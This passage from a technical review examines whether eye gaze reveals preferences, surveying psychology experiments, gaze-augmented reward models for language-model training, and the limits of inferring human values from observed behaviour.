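Zylberberg and colleagues point out that looks after the decision would also produce this reversal, because people would look at whichever item they were about to select. This is probably part of the explanation, but the pattern remained when Sepulveda and colleagues repeated their analysis without the last two fixations of each trial. Fixations in the middle of a trial also tended to last longer on the better snack in one task and on the worse snack in the other. The task therefore seems to guide gaze both before and after people are ready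 to answer.

Sepulveda and colleagues offer an explanation based on information. With several options, someone looking for the best should examine the leading candidates, and someone deciding what to discard should examine the weakest. With two options, it makes no difference which one a person examines, but people may follow the same habit because most everyday choices involve more than two.

Someone clearing out a cupboard may look longest at the food she is about to throw away, and an algorithm that treated looking time as reward would wrongly rank that food as her favorite. It would make the same mistake with a person whose job is to flag the worse of two chatbot answers.

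### Is there any extra pull from liking?

Liking may still have a smaller effect of its own. *Heuristics and Criterion Setting during Selective Encoding in Visual Decision-Making* (Schotter, Gerety and Rayner, 2012) discusses an earlier experiment by Schotter, Rayner and others. People saw two photographs and had to select the one they liked more, the one they disliked more, the older one or the newer one. During their first look at each photograph, they spent longer on the one they went on to select, except when they were selecting the one they disliked. After those first looks, they looked more at the selected photograph in every task.

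Schotter and colleagues' explanation is that people look both at whatever helps them answer the question and at what they like. These two tendencies draw their gaze to the same photograph when they are asked which one they like, but to different photographs when they are asked which one they dislike, so the difference disappears.

Mitsuda and Glaholt (2014) tested whether gaze follows liking or the task in *Gaze bias during visual preference judgments*. They showed 48 students pairs of faces and pairs of scenes and asked them to select the image they liked or the one they disliked. The students looked longer at the image they selected in both tasks, but this bias was larger when they selected the one they liked. In the dislike task, the bias appeared only in the last look. In the like task, it also appeared in the look before that, which is harder to attribute to the approaching key press.

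Mitsuda and Glaholt also found a flaw in comparisons of first looks. The first look of a trial tends to be shorter than the second, and the last look tends to be at the selected image. The selected image therefore usually gets the second, longer look in trials with two looks, but the first, shorter one in trials with three. They found this pattern in their data, with a large bias towards the selected image in trials with two or four looks and the opposite bias in trials with three, five or more. The like task had more trials with only two looks, so it could show a bias in first looks even if liking had no early effect.

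Onuma, Penwannakul and colleagues (2017), in *The effect of order of dwells on the first dwell gaze bias*, analysed the first and second looks separately. They asked 21 students which of two faces they preferred and, in another block, which was rounder. In the first look, students did not spend significantly longer on a face they went on to choose, but in the second look they did. This makes sense if people need to see both faces before they can compare them. The size of the effect did not differ between preference and roundness, and in a further experiment with wine and snacks, the effect again appeared only in the second look.

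Other results are mixed. Shimojo and colleagues found a weaker cascade for roundness than for attractiveness, but Mitsuda and Glaholt cite experiments in which the bias was nearly the same whether people chose the photograph they preferred, the more recent one or the more typical one. Even the stronger bias in like tasks may not come from liking. The students took longer over dislike decisions, and Mitsuda and Glaholt suggest that people may have more practice at picking out what they like. In all these experiments, people looked longer at the item they selected, whether or not the question was about preference.

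### Posters with and without prices

People also don't always choose what they like most when things cost money. Gunia and Murnighan (2015), in *The Tell-Tale Look*, studied this in four experiments with posters. They measured how long each poster was on the screen, which participants controlled with keys or a mouse, rather than tracking eye movements. Websites can collect the same kind of data without special equipment.

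Participants looked through four posters for as long as they liked and ranked them. They then saw the posters again with prices that depended on their own rankings, and said which one they would buy. Without prices, people looked slightly longer at their favourite. In the first experiment, 142 students spent 27.0% of their viewing time on their favourite and 24.2% on their least favourite, compared with 25% for equal viewing.

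Once there were prices, the result depended on what the favourite cost. The last experiment, with 354 adults online, compared the main possibilities:

| Price of the favourite | Did people view it longer than the others? | Intended to buy it |
|---|---|---|
| Somewhat higher than the others | Yes | 68% |
| Much higher | No | 37% |
| Somewhat lower | No | 97% |
| Much lower | No | 95% |

When the favourite poster cost $12 and the others $3 to $9, most people still wanted to buy it and viewed it longer. When it cost $50 and the others $5 to $35, most people switched to a cheaper poster. Gunia and Murnighan suggest that people then divided their time between the poster they liked and the ones they could afford.

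The results for cheap favourites pose the biggest problem for inferring preferences from viewing time. Nearly everyone intended to buy the poster they liked best, so liking and choice agreed, yet they viewed it no longer than the others. Gunia and Murnighan's explanation is that the decision was so easy that people could spend their time browsing the other posters. This fits the view that people look to gather information, since someone who already knows what she will buy has little left to learn about it.

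The differences were small throughout, so a non-significant result doesn't prove that viewing time and liking were unrelated. In the third experiment, which used much higher and somewhat lower prices, neither group viewed its favourite significantly longer, but the effect was close to significant when the two groups were combined. The evidence for a difference between somewhat higher and much higher prices is stronger, because the last experiment compared them directly and found a significant difference.

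Participants thought they simply looked longer at the posters they liked more. In the first experiment, they estimated that when there were no prices, they had spent 39% of their time on their favourite poster and 21% on their least favourite. In the third, they believed that even after seeing the prices, they had looked at their favourite about twice as long as their least favourite, but the recordings showed no significant difference.

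## Does gaze improve the reward models used to train AI?

Gaze helped robots learn from demonstrations because the actions alone left the person's goal unclear. Developers of language models start with more information, because they have the full text of both answers and know which one the judge prefers. Gaze is worth collecting only if it improves a reward model that already uses the text and the judge's choice.

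Researchers have tried two kinds of gaze data. Measured gaze comes from an eye tracker or webcam that records a person reading the answers. Synthetic gaze comes from a model that predicts how people would read the text. Developers can add synthetic gaze to the comparisons they already have without recording anyone, but it is less clear how a prediction made from the text could give a reward model new information.

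### GazeReward

GazeReward, which Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Seeing Eye to AI*, adds synthetic gaze to an ordinary reward model. It works as follows:

1. Give the prompt and one answer to a gaze predictor, a network that other researchers had trained on recordings of people reading. It outputs one or more reading features for each token (a word or part of a word).
2. Pass these features through a small network, the projector, which turns them into vectors of the same size as the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens inside the reward model.
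3. Combine the two. One version puts the gaze vectors in front of the text vectors, and the other adds each gaze vector to the vector of the matching token.
4. Let the reward model compute a score from the combined input.
5. Train the reward model and the projector on people's comparisons with the Bradley–Terry loss, so that preferred answers score higher. The gaze predictor stays fixed.

The researchers tried two gaze predictors. One outputs only the total reading time for each token. The other also outputs the length of the first fixation, the number of fixations, the time before a reader moves on to the right, and the proportion of readers who fixate the word.

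The researchers trained separate reward models on two sets of human judgements, OASST1 and HelpSteer2, and tested them on comparisons held out from each. They also tested the OASST1 models on RewardBench, a public benchmark for reward models. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which the model scored the preferred answer higher.

| Test set | Base model | Text only | Best version with synthetic gaze |
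|---|---|---|---|
| OASST1 | Llama 3 8B | 65.5 | 71.5 |
| OASST1 | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 65.9 | 70.2 |
| OASST1 | Mistral 7B | 66.3 | 71.0 |
| HelpSteer2 | Llama 3 8B | 53.3 | 62.4 |
| HelpSteer2 | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 54.7 | 62.3 |
| HelpSteer2 | Mistral 7B | 54.1 | 58.7 |
| RewardBench | Llama 3 8B | 50.9 | 58.5 |
| RewardBench | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 46.9 | 58.4 |
| RewardBench | Mistral 7B | 41.2 | 60.5 |

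On OASST1 and HelpSteer2, every combination of gaze predictor, features and base model did better on average than the same base model without gaze. But the test sets are small, with 416 and 364 comparisons respectively, so a gain of six percentage points on OASST1 amounts to about 25 comparisons. The paper's largest gain, more than 40% for Mistral on RewardBench, is relative to a starting accuracy of 41.2%, which is below the 50% expected from guessing between two answers.

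### What a prediction from the text can add

The gaze predictor and the reward model receive the same text. If $f$ is the gaze predictor, then for any person's choice

$$P(\text{choice} \mid \text{text},\, f(\text{text})) = P(\text{choice} \mid \text{text}),$$

because anyone who has the text could compute $f(\text{text})$ from it. Synthetic gaze therefore contains no information about an individual judge that the text lacks.

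Suppose 70 out of 100 people prefer answer A to answer B. The best prediction from the text is that everyone prefers A, which is right for 70 of them. The synthetic gaze is the same for all 100, so it can't be used to tell the other 30 apart, and no reward model that uses it can exceed 70% accuracy on this pair. A reward model that uses measured gaze could be more accurate if those 30 people read the answers differently.

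Synthetic gaze can still raise accuracy when a reward model is well below that limit. For example, a formula might predict the prices of rectangular plots of land from their length and width. If the formula can only add up its inputs, including area as another input will make it much more accurate, even though area is just length times width and so provides no new information. Similarly, a reward model trained on a few thousand comparisons may not learn which properties of a text matter, and predicted reading time combines several of them, such as the length and rarity of words, in one number.

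The gaze predictors were also trained on recordings of real readers, so they add some evidence about people that the comparisons don't contain. That evidence is about how people in general read particular words, not about what the judge wants.

The gain might also have little to do with reading. Putting gaze vectors in front of the text roughly doubles the length of the input, which lets the reward model do more computation. Extra inputs can also act as regularisation, which keeps a model from fitting chance patterns in its training data. Comparing models with and without gaze inputs can't establish whether the gain comes from these effects or from a better representation of the text.

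If gaze data helps mainly by representing useful properties for the reward model, the benefit should shrink as models get larger and train on more comparisons, because they can then learn those properties themselves. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and about 6,000 training comparisons from each dataset. They adjusted only a small set of added weights and left larger models and datasets to future work.

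### Spreading each look over several words

The argument also implies that changing the form of the gaze features could improve a reward model even with the same gaze predictor. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) found such an effect in *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling*.

GazeReward assigns all of a word's predicted reading time to that word. But people reading English take in letters on both sides of the point they fixate, about 3 or 4 to the left and 14 or 15 to the right. Lee and colleagues therefore spread the reading time of each token over its neighbours. Token $i$ receives a share of token $j$'s reading time in proportion to

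$$k_{j \to i} = \exp\left(-\frac{(i-j)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ has one value for tokens to the left and another for tokens to the right. The shares add up to 1, so the total reading time doesn't change. The reward model learns both values of $\sigma$ during training.

For Llama 3 8B on OASST1, the learned values averaged 0.80 on the left and 3.47 on the right. With these values, a token in the middle of a long answer keeps about 19% of its reading time and passes 72% to the tokens after it and 9% to those before it.

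This version predicted 74.8% of the OASST1 comparisons correctly, compared with 69.2% for GazeReward's original method on the same base model. Accuracy rose from 59.5% to 62.6% on HelpSteer2, and from 65.7% to 74.2% on UltraFeedback, a larger dataset. Lee and colleagues compared their method with GazeReward and not with a text-only model, so these gains show that spreading the gaze features helps, but not whether gaze itself does.

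They also tested which part of the idea mattered, again with Llama 3 8B on OASST1:

| How the reading time is spread | Accuracy | Standard deviation across six training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all (GazeReward) | 69.2% | 4.9 |
| Equally over one token to the left and four to the right | 70.2% | 1.2 |
| Bell-shaped, with a fixed 1:4 ratio of left to right | 71.5% | 2.3 |
| Bell-shaped, with one learned width for both sides | 74.2% | 1.9 |
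| Bell-shaped, with separate learned widths | 74.8% | 1.3 |

A spread with the same width on both sides doesn't match how people read English, yet it did almost as well as one with separate widths. On HelpSteer2, the learned spread was actually wider on the left than on the right. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from smoothing the features rather than copying human attention. Lee and colleagues similarly suggest that their results varied less between training runs because spreading out the predicted reading times limits the effect of a single wrong prediction, which can give one token a very high value.

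### Dividing one reward among many words

Predicted gaze can also help later, when developers use the reward model to train a language model. The reward model gives one score to a whole answer, which may be hundreds of words long, so training has to rely on trial and error to find which words contributed to the score.

Galliamov, Titov and Pershin (2025), in *Enhancing RLHF with Human Gaze Modeling*, used predicted gaze to divide an answer's reward among its tokens. Suppose a four-word answer earns a reward of 2, and the predicted looking times for its words are 100, 300, 500 and 100 milliseconds. If each word gets a share in proportion to its looking time, the rewards are 0.2, 0.6, 1.0 and 0.2. The total is still 2, but the language model gets feedback on each word.

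Galliamov and colleagues tested both this method and a reward model with gaze inputs. They report that training with gaze converged faster than training without it, and that the results were as good or slightly better. We would expect this if predicted gaze helps identify which words matter but provides little information about which answers people prefer. Faster training is still useful because this stage takes a lot of computing power.

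### How people read the answers that others rejected

Measured gaze could contain information that the text doesn't. In *OASST-ETC Dataset*, Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) used a laboratory eye tracker to record people's gaze as they read the kind of text that reward models score. Twenty-four people read pairs of answers to questions from OASST1, rating each answer before going on to the next step, and then chose between the two. The researchers assigned each of the 360 questions to three people, who could skip some questions if they didn't know enough about the subject.

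People spent more time and made more fixations per word on rejected answers, and their first fixation on a word lasted longer. The differences were small, between 0.17 and 0.20 standard deviations. At 0.20, guessing that people prefer the answer with less reading time per word would be right about 58% of the time. For the answers on which all three readers agreed, the difference in reading time was 0.26 standard deviations, and the same guess would be right about 60% of the time.

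Time per word measures something different from total time, so these results don't necessarily contradict the idea that people look longer at what they like. A confusing or badly written answer takes more time per word to read. The preferred answers were also much longer, so people may have skimmed them. A reward model that used gaze would need to learn that a long total time and a long time per word can have opposite meanings.

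Lopez-Cardona and colleagues took the labels "preferred" and "rejected" from the original dataset, not from the people whose eyes they tracked. The study therefore shows how people read answers that others had rejected, but not whether a person's gaze predicts their own choice.

They also ran one of GazeReward's gaze predictors on the same answers. The predicted difference in total reading time per word between preferred and rejected answers was 0.12 standard deviations, compared with 0.20 in the recordings. The predicted difference for first fixations was about as large as the recorded one, but the predicted difference in the number of fixations was not significant. Some of the difference in how people read the two kinds of answer can therefore be predicted from the text, as GazeReward's results suggest. The rest could be information that only a recording provides, or a failure of the predictor,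 which was trained on only 800 sentences, none from this kind of task.

### Gaze in direct preference optimisation

Some developers skip the reward model and use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons themselves. DPO treats the change in an answer's probability as its reward:

$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

Here $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the model being trained assigns to answer $y$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is its probability under a frozen copy of the original model, and $\beta$ is a constant. DPO puts these rewards into the Bradley–Terry formula and trains the model on people's choices, which raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones.

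A comparison records which answer the judge preferred but not how strongly, so direct preference optimization (DPO) treats a narrow preference like an overwhelming one. Gaze might show how strong the preference was. An early attempt, *The Pupil Becomes the Master* (Kiegeland, 2024), used eye-tracking feedback with DPO to control the sentiment of generated text and concluded that gaze can be a valuable signal for tuning language models.

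Bondar, Reich and Jäger (2025), in *AlEYEgnment*, applied the idea to grammar. They used recordings of 38 people reading 153 pairs of sentences, each with one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence, and treated the grammatical one as preferred. This test favours gaze, because psychologists already know that grammatical errors make people slow down and look back.

The researchers added a term to the DPO loss:

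$$L = L_{\text{DPO}} + \alpha \cos(h_1, h_0)\, \lVert g_1 - g_0 \rVert$$

The vectors $h_1$ and $h_0$ are the model's internal representations of the two sentences, and $g_1$ and $g_0$ describe how people read them. The cosine is close to 1 when the representations are similar. The new term therefore pushes the representations apart, and pushes harder the more differently people read the two sentences. If the gaze distance is 2 for one pair and 0.5 for another, the push is four times as strong for the first pair.

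After training, a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters judged new sentences from the text alone. Some were similar in style to the training sentences and others were not.

| Training | Accuracy on similar sentences | Accuracy on different sentences |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6% | 72.9% |
| DPO | 72.6% | 67.2% |
| DPO with a push that ignores gaze | 76.2% | 73.7% |
| DPO with a push that depends on gaze | 80.2% | 79.3% |

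Ordinary DPO made the model worse, perhaps because 153 pairs are too few. The gaze version of DPO did clearly better than the untrained model. But about half of its advantage over ordinary DPO came from pushing the representations apart, which helped even without gaze data.

The source of the other half is less clear. Multiplying by gaze distances also changes the push's overall strength and makes it vary between examples, and either change might help. Bondar and colleagues could have tested this by shuffling the gaze distances among the sentence pairs.

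Averaging gaze over readers made little difference with the full set of gaze features. With only counts of fixations and other eye movements, it reduced accuracy from 79.5% to 76.2% on similar sentences and from 78.8% to 73.1% on different ones. These results are also puzzling, because averaging should give a clearer measure of how much the error disrupted reading. Each person had read only one sentence of each pair, so a gaze distance includes differences between two readers, which averaging should remove. At least for the counts, some of the benefit of gaze seems to have come from variation between readers.

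Bondar and colleagues also tried adding synthetic gaze for 30 more pairs. Accuracy changed by less than half a percentage point compared with using the averaged counts alone.

### Eyes and mouse on an ordinary web page

*Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of measured gaze in a reward model. Its dataset, IFLLM, covers 59 online workers who used their own computers at home. The workers chose a topic, asked at least three questions about it and said which answers they preferred. In 695 cases, they compared two answers side by side, written by different language models. About ten times a second, the website recorded the mouse's position and a webcam estimate of where the person was looking.

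The researchers computed more than 100 features from these recordings, including the time spent on each answer and how far down the person had read. They used a random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees, to predict which answer the person preferred. For comparison, they trained ModernBERT, a small language model, on the text alone.

| Information | Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
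| Text | ModernBERT | 55.5% |
| Text, with mouse and gaze | ModernBERT | 59.0% |
| All features | Random forest | 60.7% |
| Selected features without the mouse | Random forest | 60.9% |
| Selected features without gaze | Random forest | 62.7% |
| Selected features with both | Random forest | 64.2% |

The text was a poor predictor of which answer users preferred, because all the answers came from capable models and few had obvious errors. Claude Sonnet 4.6, given the question and both answers, agreed with the users only 53% of the time. Information about the reader should help most when the text predicts preferences this poorly.

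Gaze data did help, but most of the improvement came from mouse data. Adding gaze to the mouse data raised accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, or about ten comparisons out of 695, while adding mouse data to gaze raised it by 3.3 points. The standard errors were about one point, so the benefit of gaze is uncertain.

Mouse data was useful partly because the longer answers didn't fit in their boxes, so people had to move the mouse to an answer to scroll through it. The mouse position therefore closely matched where they were looking. How far someone read was a good sign of preference, because people tended to finish the answers they liked. For short answers, which needed no scrolling, the random forest relied more on gaze.

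Some of this may reflect a decision the user had already made. Chang and colleagues tried to exclude the periods when users were marking their preferences or typing, but only for some features. The others cover the whole recording, so they could include a final look at the preferred answer or a mouse movement made while reporting the choice.

### Selecting features before testing

The figure of 64.2% is probably too high because the test data influenced which features the model used. Chang and colleagues trained a random forest on all the comparisons, kept its 50 most useful features and only then divided the data into five parts for five-fold cross-validation. This method trains the model on four parts and tests it on the fifth, repeating until each part has been the test set. The test is fair only if the test part has no influence on the model.

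Suppose 100 features had nothing to do with preference. Each would agree with about half of the 695 choices, but the best of them would agree with about 55% by luck. If a researcher picked that feature after looking at all the data, it would also seem to work in each test part, because those parts contain the lucky agreements that led to its selection.

Without feature selection, accuracy was 60.7%, still about five points better than text alone. Removing useless features can also produce a real improvement, so the true accuracy with the selected features could be anywhere between 60.7% and 64.2%. Repeating the selection within each set of training data would resolve this uncertainty. Until then, the 1.5 points from gaze are hard to interpret, because the selection step alone changed accuracy by more than twice as much.

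The models that scored 55% and 64% differ in type as well as in the information they received. When ModernBERT received the selected mouse and gaze features as text, it improved by only 3.5 points.

### From better predictions to better answers

A reward model is useful to developers only if it helps them train a better language model. Chang and colleagues therefore used each reward model's predictions to train eight small language models with a variant of DPO that accounts for how confident each prediction is. GPT-4.1 mini then scored answers from before and after this training from 1 to 10.

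| Source of the preferences | Average gain in score |
|---|---|
| Users' stated choices | 0.11 |
| Predictions from text | 0.12 |
| Predictions with gaze but without the mouse | 0.11 |
| Predictions with both | 0.19 |
| Predictions with the mouse but without gaze | 0.35 |

The most accurate predictions did not produce the best language models. Removing gaze reduced prediction accuracy from 64.2% to 62.7% but increased the language models' gain from 0.19 to 0.35. Chang and colleagues think the model with both signals fitted noise in the gaze data, which hurt the language models' longer answers most.

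Noise is a plausible explanation. Chang and colleagues used the free webcam tracker WebGazer. Even the average error its makers report covers several lines of text, and in an older version, Psarra and colleagues measured errors large enough to confuse two answers shown side by side. Chang and colleagues used large text and required users to pass an accuracy check, but they set the threshold at only 70% to avoid excluding too many people.

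The evidence that gaze did harm is not strong, though. The difference between 0.35 and 0.19 is only about twice its standard error, and leaving out gaze gave the larger gain for only five of the eight language models. A flaw in the accuracy figures could also explain part of the mismatch. If feature selection made gaze look more useful than it was, gaze may never have had a real advantage to carry over into training.

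The mouse model predicted more than a third of the stated choices incorrectly, yet its predictions were better for training than the choices themselves. Chang and colleagues point out that the predictions came with a degree of confidence and the choices did not, so they had to train on the choices with ordinary DPO. A model can learn more from a few clear preferences than from many that are nearly random. Papadopoulos and colleagues' work on pairs of images also suggests that gaze may be more useful for judging confidence than for predicting the choice. But the predictions from text also came with a degree of confidence and gave a gain of only 0.12, so the mouse data must have contributed something more.

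Another language model gave most of these scores. Human judges rated only 30 pairs of answers, all from one of the trained models. They preferred its answers after training on predictions from both mouse and gaze, but not after training on predictions from text. Chang and colleagues did not report a similar check for the mouse alone, which had the largest gain.

### A test with shuffled gaze

Better controls would answer many of these questions. Sarch, Campbell and colleagues (2026) provide a good example from a different task in *Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze*. They trained a model to answer questions about images, where answers are right or wrong rather than a matter of preference.

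The researchers first recorded people's gaze in 7,109 trials as they read charts, counted objects or searched for something in a picture. They gave each image, question and list of fixations to a large model, which wrote out a chain of reasoning and linked each step to a place in the image. They then trained a smaller model on these examples. In some versions the large model had to explain every fixation, while in others it could choose which ones to use. In two control versions, the large model either received no gaze data or had to explain every fixation in a list taken from a different image and question.

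| Gaze in the training examples | Accuracy | Match with human gaze (bits per fixation) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.2% | 0.71 |
| Every fixation, shuffled between examples | 55.8% | 0.01 |
| Every fixation | 55.9% | 1.04 |
| Selected fixations only | 62.8% | 0.82 |
| Fixations as optional suggestions | 65.3% | 0.84 |

The last column measures how well the model's pointing predicts where people looked, compared with a map that treats every place equally. Half of the human data scored 1.97 bits at predicting the other half.

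Shuffled gaze has the same format and total number of fixations as real gaze, but no connection with the question. When the large model had to explain every fixation, accuracy was no better with real gaze than with shuffled gaze. Real gaze taught the smaller model to point where people look, but this didn't help it answer correctly. Both versions did much worse than the version without gaze, so forcing the model to account for every human fixation did harm.

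Using gaze as an optional suggestion worked better, with accuracy 1.1 points higher than without gaze. This advantage disappeared after further training by reinforcement learning, when both versions reached 68.8%. But gaze had a lasting effect on how the model reasoned about images. The gaze version still pointed to the right place in 84.1% of the reasoning steps that the researchers checked, compared with 79.8% for the version without gaze.

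The same kind of control would help explain the gains from GazeReward. Researchers could train one reward model with the correct synthetic gaze, one with synthetic gaze from other answers, and one without gaze. If gaze from other answers helped as much as the correct gaze, the gain would come from regularisation or extra computation. If only the correct gaze helped, the gain would come from a better representation of the text.

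Researchers can use measured gaze to test whether it carries information about individual preferences. They can swap the recordings of two people who read the same pair of answers but preferred different ones. A reward model that had learned only how people in general read those answers would predict their choices equally well after the swap. If its predictions got worse, the recordings would have contained information about each person's preference that the text could not provide.

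## Could a reward learned from gaze stand for what a person values?

Some researchers hope that AI systems could learn what people want by observing them, which they call value learning. Gaze would give such systems far more to observe than choices alone. But a system that acts on a learned reward will encounter situations that no one has recorded, and a reward that predicts past looks and choices well can still be wrong about what the person wants.

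### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, began by describing all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. If the reward depends only on the state, a policy is optimal when no other action would lead to a better future:

$$P_a V \le P_\pi V \quad \text{for every action } a$$

Here $V$ lists the total future reward from each state if the person keeps acting as observed. $P_a$ contains the probabilities of each next state under action $a$, and $P_\pi$ contains the same probabilities for the action the person takes.

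Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) note that a reward of zero everywhere always satisfies these conditions. $V$ is then also zero, so both sides are equal and every action is optimal. Even if a shopper buys chocolate every week, those purchases are consistent with a reward under which the shopper values nothing.

Some of this ambiguity is harmless, since doubling every reward or adding a constant to all of them doesn't change which behaviour is best. An observer can reduce the rest by watching the person in more situations. If the chocolate is also the cheapest snack, for example, he can see what she chooses when the prices change. But this works only if he knows how her preferences lead to her actions.

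### The problem of the unknown planner

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) studied what happens when the observer doesn't know this. They describe a person as a pair, a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$ that turns the reward into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. A pair fits the observed policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$.

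For any reward function at all, some planner makes it fit. Three pairs fit a shopper who always buys chocolate rather than nuts:

| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Chocolate more than nuts | Takes what she wants most |
| Nuts more than chocolate | Takes what she wants least |
| Neither | Takes the chocolate regardless |

More observations can't separate these pairs, because they all predict the same behaviour in every situation. A system that picked the wrong pair could do great harm. Armstrong and Mindermann show that, whatever the system does, the observer can't rule out a loss at least half as large as the worst possible loss.

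Preferring the simplest explanation does not clearly rule out the second and third rows, even though they seem absurd. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest program that would produce the reward and planner. Reversing both takes only a few extra characters, so the second row is about as simple as the first. The third row is also simple because it needs only a description of the behaviour and a planner that ignores the reward.

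A realistic account of a person is probably longer than any of these, because it has to describe their biases in detail. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An accurate planner would have to reproduce such differences. This part of the argument is a conjecture, and the whole result depends on using a reasonable programming language.

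People still judge each other's wishes and mistakes every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone, such as that others usually try to get what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and an AI system would need some too.

### Snakes

For choices, the assumption that people try to get what they want is reasonable. The equivalent assumption for gaze, that people look at what they want, fails for anything dangerous. Suppose the probability that a walker looks at a snake rather than a rock is

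$$P(\text{snake}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta (r_{\text{snake}} - r_{\text{rock}})}},$$

where $r$ is how much she likes each one and $\beta$ is how strongly liking attracts her eyes. A snake enthusiast might have a difference in liking of +2 and a $\beta$ of 1. Someone who fears snakes and watches for threats might have a difference of −2 and a $\beta$ of −1. Both look at the snake 88% of the time. These are the first two rows of the shopper's table again, but here both kinds of person exist.

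*Automatic attention does not equal automatic fear* (2007) compared 23 snake and spider experts with 25 non-experts. Pictures of the animals attracted everyone's attention, but only the non-experts rated them negatively. Purkis, one of the researchers, said that everyone attends to these animals because they are potentially dangerous (University of Queensland, 2008). The study measured attention with visual search, not eye tracking.

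An eye-tracking experiment supports the same conclusion. In *The bigger the threat, the longer the gaze?*, Štolhoferová, Frynta and colleagues (2023) showed 142 people in Somaliland and Czechia pairs of photographs, each pair showing the same snake in a threatening posture and a relaxed one. None of the participants reported strongly liking or fearing snakes, and they could look freely at each pair for five seconds. Out of about 18 fixations per pair, a cobra with its hood spread received 1.85 more than a relaxed one. For vipers the difference was 0.46, and for other snakes it was not significant.

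An observer can't fix the problem by treating long looks as a sign of fear. In *A novel probe of attentional bias for threat in specific phobia* (Woronko, Jessup and colleagues, 2023), 62 people moved a mouse over blurred pictures to reveal them, as a substitute for eye tracking. Those with a snake phobia spent less time on threatening pictures than the others, and less still after the first one. Pleasant pictures attract the eyes as well. *Eye movement assessment of selective attentional capture by emotional pictures* (Nummenmaa, Hyona and Calvo, 2006) found that people comparing two pictures for pleasantness were more likely to look first at a pleasant or unpleasant picture than at a neutral one.

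If the walker steps back from the snake, most observers would conclude that she fears it. They would be relying on a normative assumption about stepping back, which is much safer than any assumption about looking.

### Reading a signal as a choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, set out a general way to state such assumptions. They treat any signal from a person as a choice $c$ from a set of options $\mathcal{C}$, even if the person never thought of it as a choice. A grounding function $\psi$ links each option to what a robot would do, or to several possibilities with different probabilities. The probability of the signal is then

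$$P(c \mid r, \mathcal{C}) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \psi(c)}[r(\xi)]\right)}{\sum_{c' \in \mathcal{C}} \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \psi(c')}[r(\xi)]\right)},$$

where $\xi$ is a possible course of events, $r(\xi)$ is its reward, and $\beta$ is how reliably the person picks the better option. With two options that stand for themselves and $\beta = 1$, this is the Bradley–Terry formula.

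| Signal | Options | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Picking one of two robot movements | The two movements | The movement itself |
| Switching a robot off | Switch it off, or do nothing | The robot stops where it is, or carries on |
| Giving an instruction | Everything the person could have said | Any behaviour that fits the words |
| The state of a room when the robot arrives | Every state the room could be in | Whatever people could have done to leave it that way |

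Suppose a robot is about to cross a rug, and its owner switches it off. Beforehand, the robot considered crossing equally likely to be worth −2 or +2 to her. Stopping is worth 0. With $\beta = 1$, she would switch it off 88% of the time in the first case and 12% in the second, so the robot should now be 88% sure that she minds.

Jeon and colleagues don't cover gaze, but they offer the formula as a way to model signals that no one has used yet. To apply it to a fixation, an observer has to specify each part of the formula.

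An observer who infers a reward from a shopper's gaze must decide what her options were. They might be every point in view, every product on the shelf, or only the products she had noticed. She could also have closed her eyes or walked away. Jeon and colleagues warn that an observer can misjudge an unstated set of options and then learn the wrong reward.

It is harder still to tell from gaze which value belongs to which item. Suppose the observer knows that one snack is worth 6 points to the shopper and the other 5, but not which is which. The chocolate is familiar to her and the nuts are new. If she looks at the nuts, it may be because they are new rather than because she values them more.

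If looking at a snack stands for getting it, she would look at the nuts 73% of the time if she preferred them and 27% of the time if she preferred the chocolate. An observer who starts at 50% and sees her look at the nuts becomes 73% sure that she prefers them. But a look might instead stand for learning about a snack and then buying whichever seems better. With the uncertainties used earlier, looking at the nuts is then worth 6.2 points on average and looking at the chocolate 6.0, whichever snack she currently prefers. She is equally likely to look at the nuts in either case, so the observer should remain at 50%.

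The other two views of gaze fit the formula badly. If her eyes go to whatever stands out, the look doesn't stand for any outcome and $\beta$ is effectively zero. If looking at something helps make her like it, $r$ changes while she looks, but the formula treats $r$ as fixed.

In the snake example, a sensible grounding can even reverse the conclusion. If looking at the snake stands for keeping a safe distance and looking away stands for possibly stepping on it, the observer correctly infers that a frightened walker wants to avoid the snake. But he would infer the same about an enthusiast who was just enjoying the view. The formula makes his assumption explicit, but he can't use it to decide which assumption to make.

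Combining many looks increases the error from a wrong assumption. Jeon and colleagues multiply the probabilities of separate signals, which is valid if the signals are independent once the reward is known. Successive fixations are not independent in this way, because where people look next depends heavily on where they have just looked. If the shopper looks at the nuts twelve times and the chocolate eight times, an observer who treats each look as independent evidence that she wants that snack will put the odds that she prefers the nuts at $e^{12-8}$, or about 55 to 1.

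### Where a reward for looking stops

The question of grounding does not arise for the models of visual search described earlier, because they do not treat fixations as evidence of anything beyond where a person looks. They learn a reward over scanpaths, such as the $r = \log D$ of Yang and colleagues' model. This reward is useful for predicting gaze or pointing a camera.

A household robot that maximised such a reward could score well by pointing its camera at the microwave, and it would get no reward for heating dinner. Inferring from the same recording that the person wanted a hot meal would require information about why they looked at the microwave, which the learned reward doesn't contain.

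### What the person has seen

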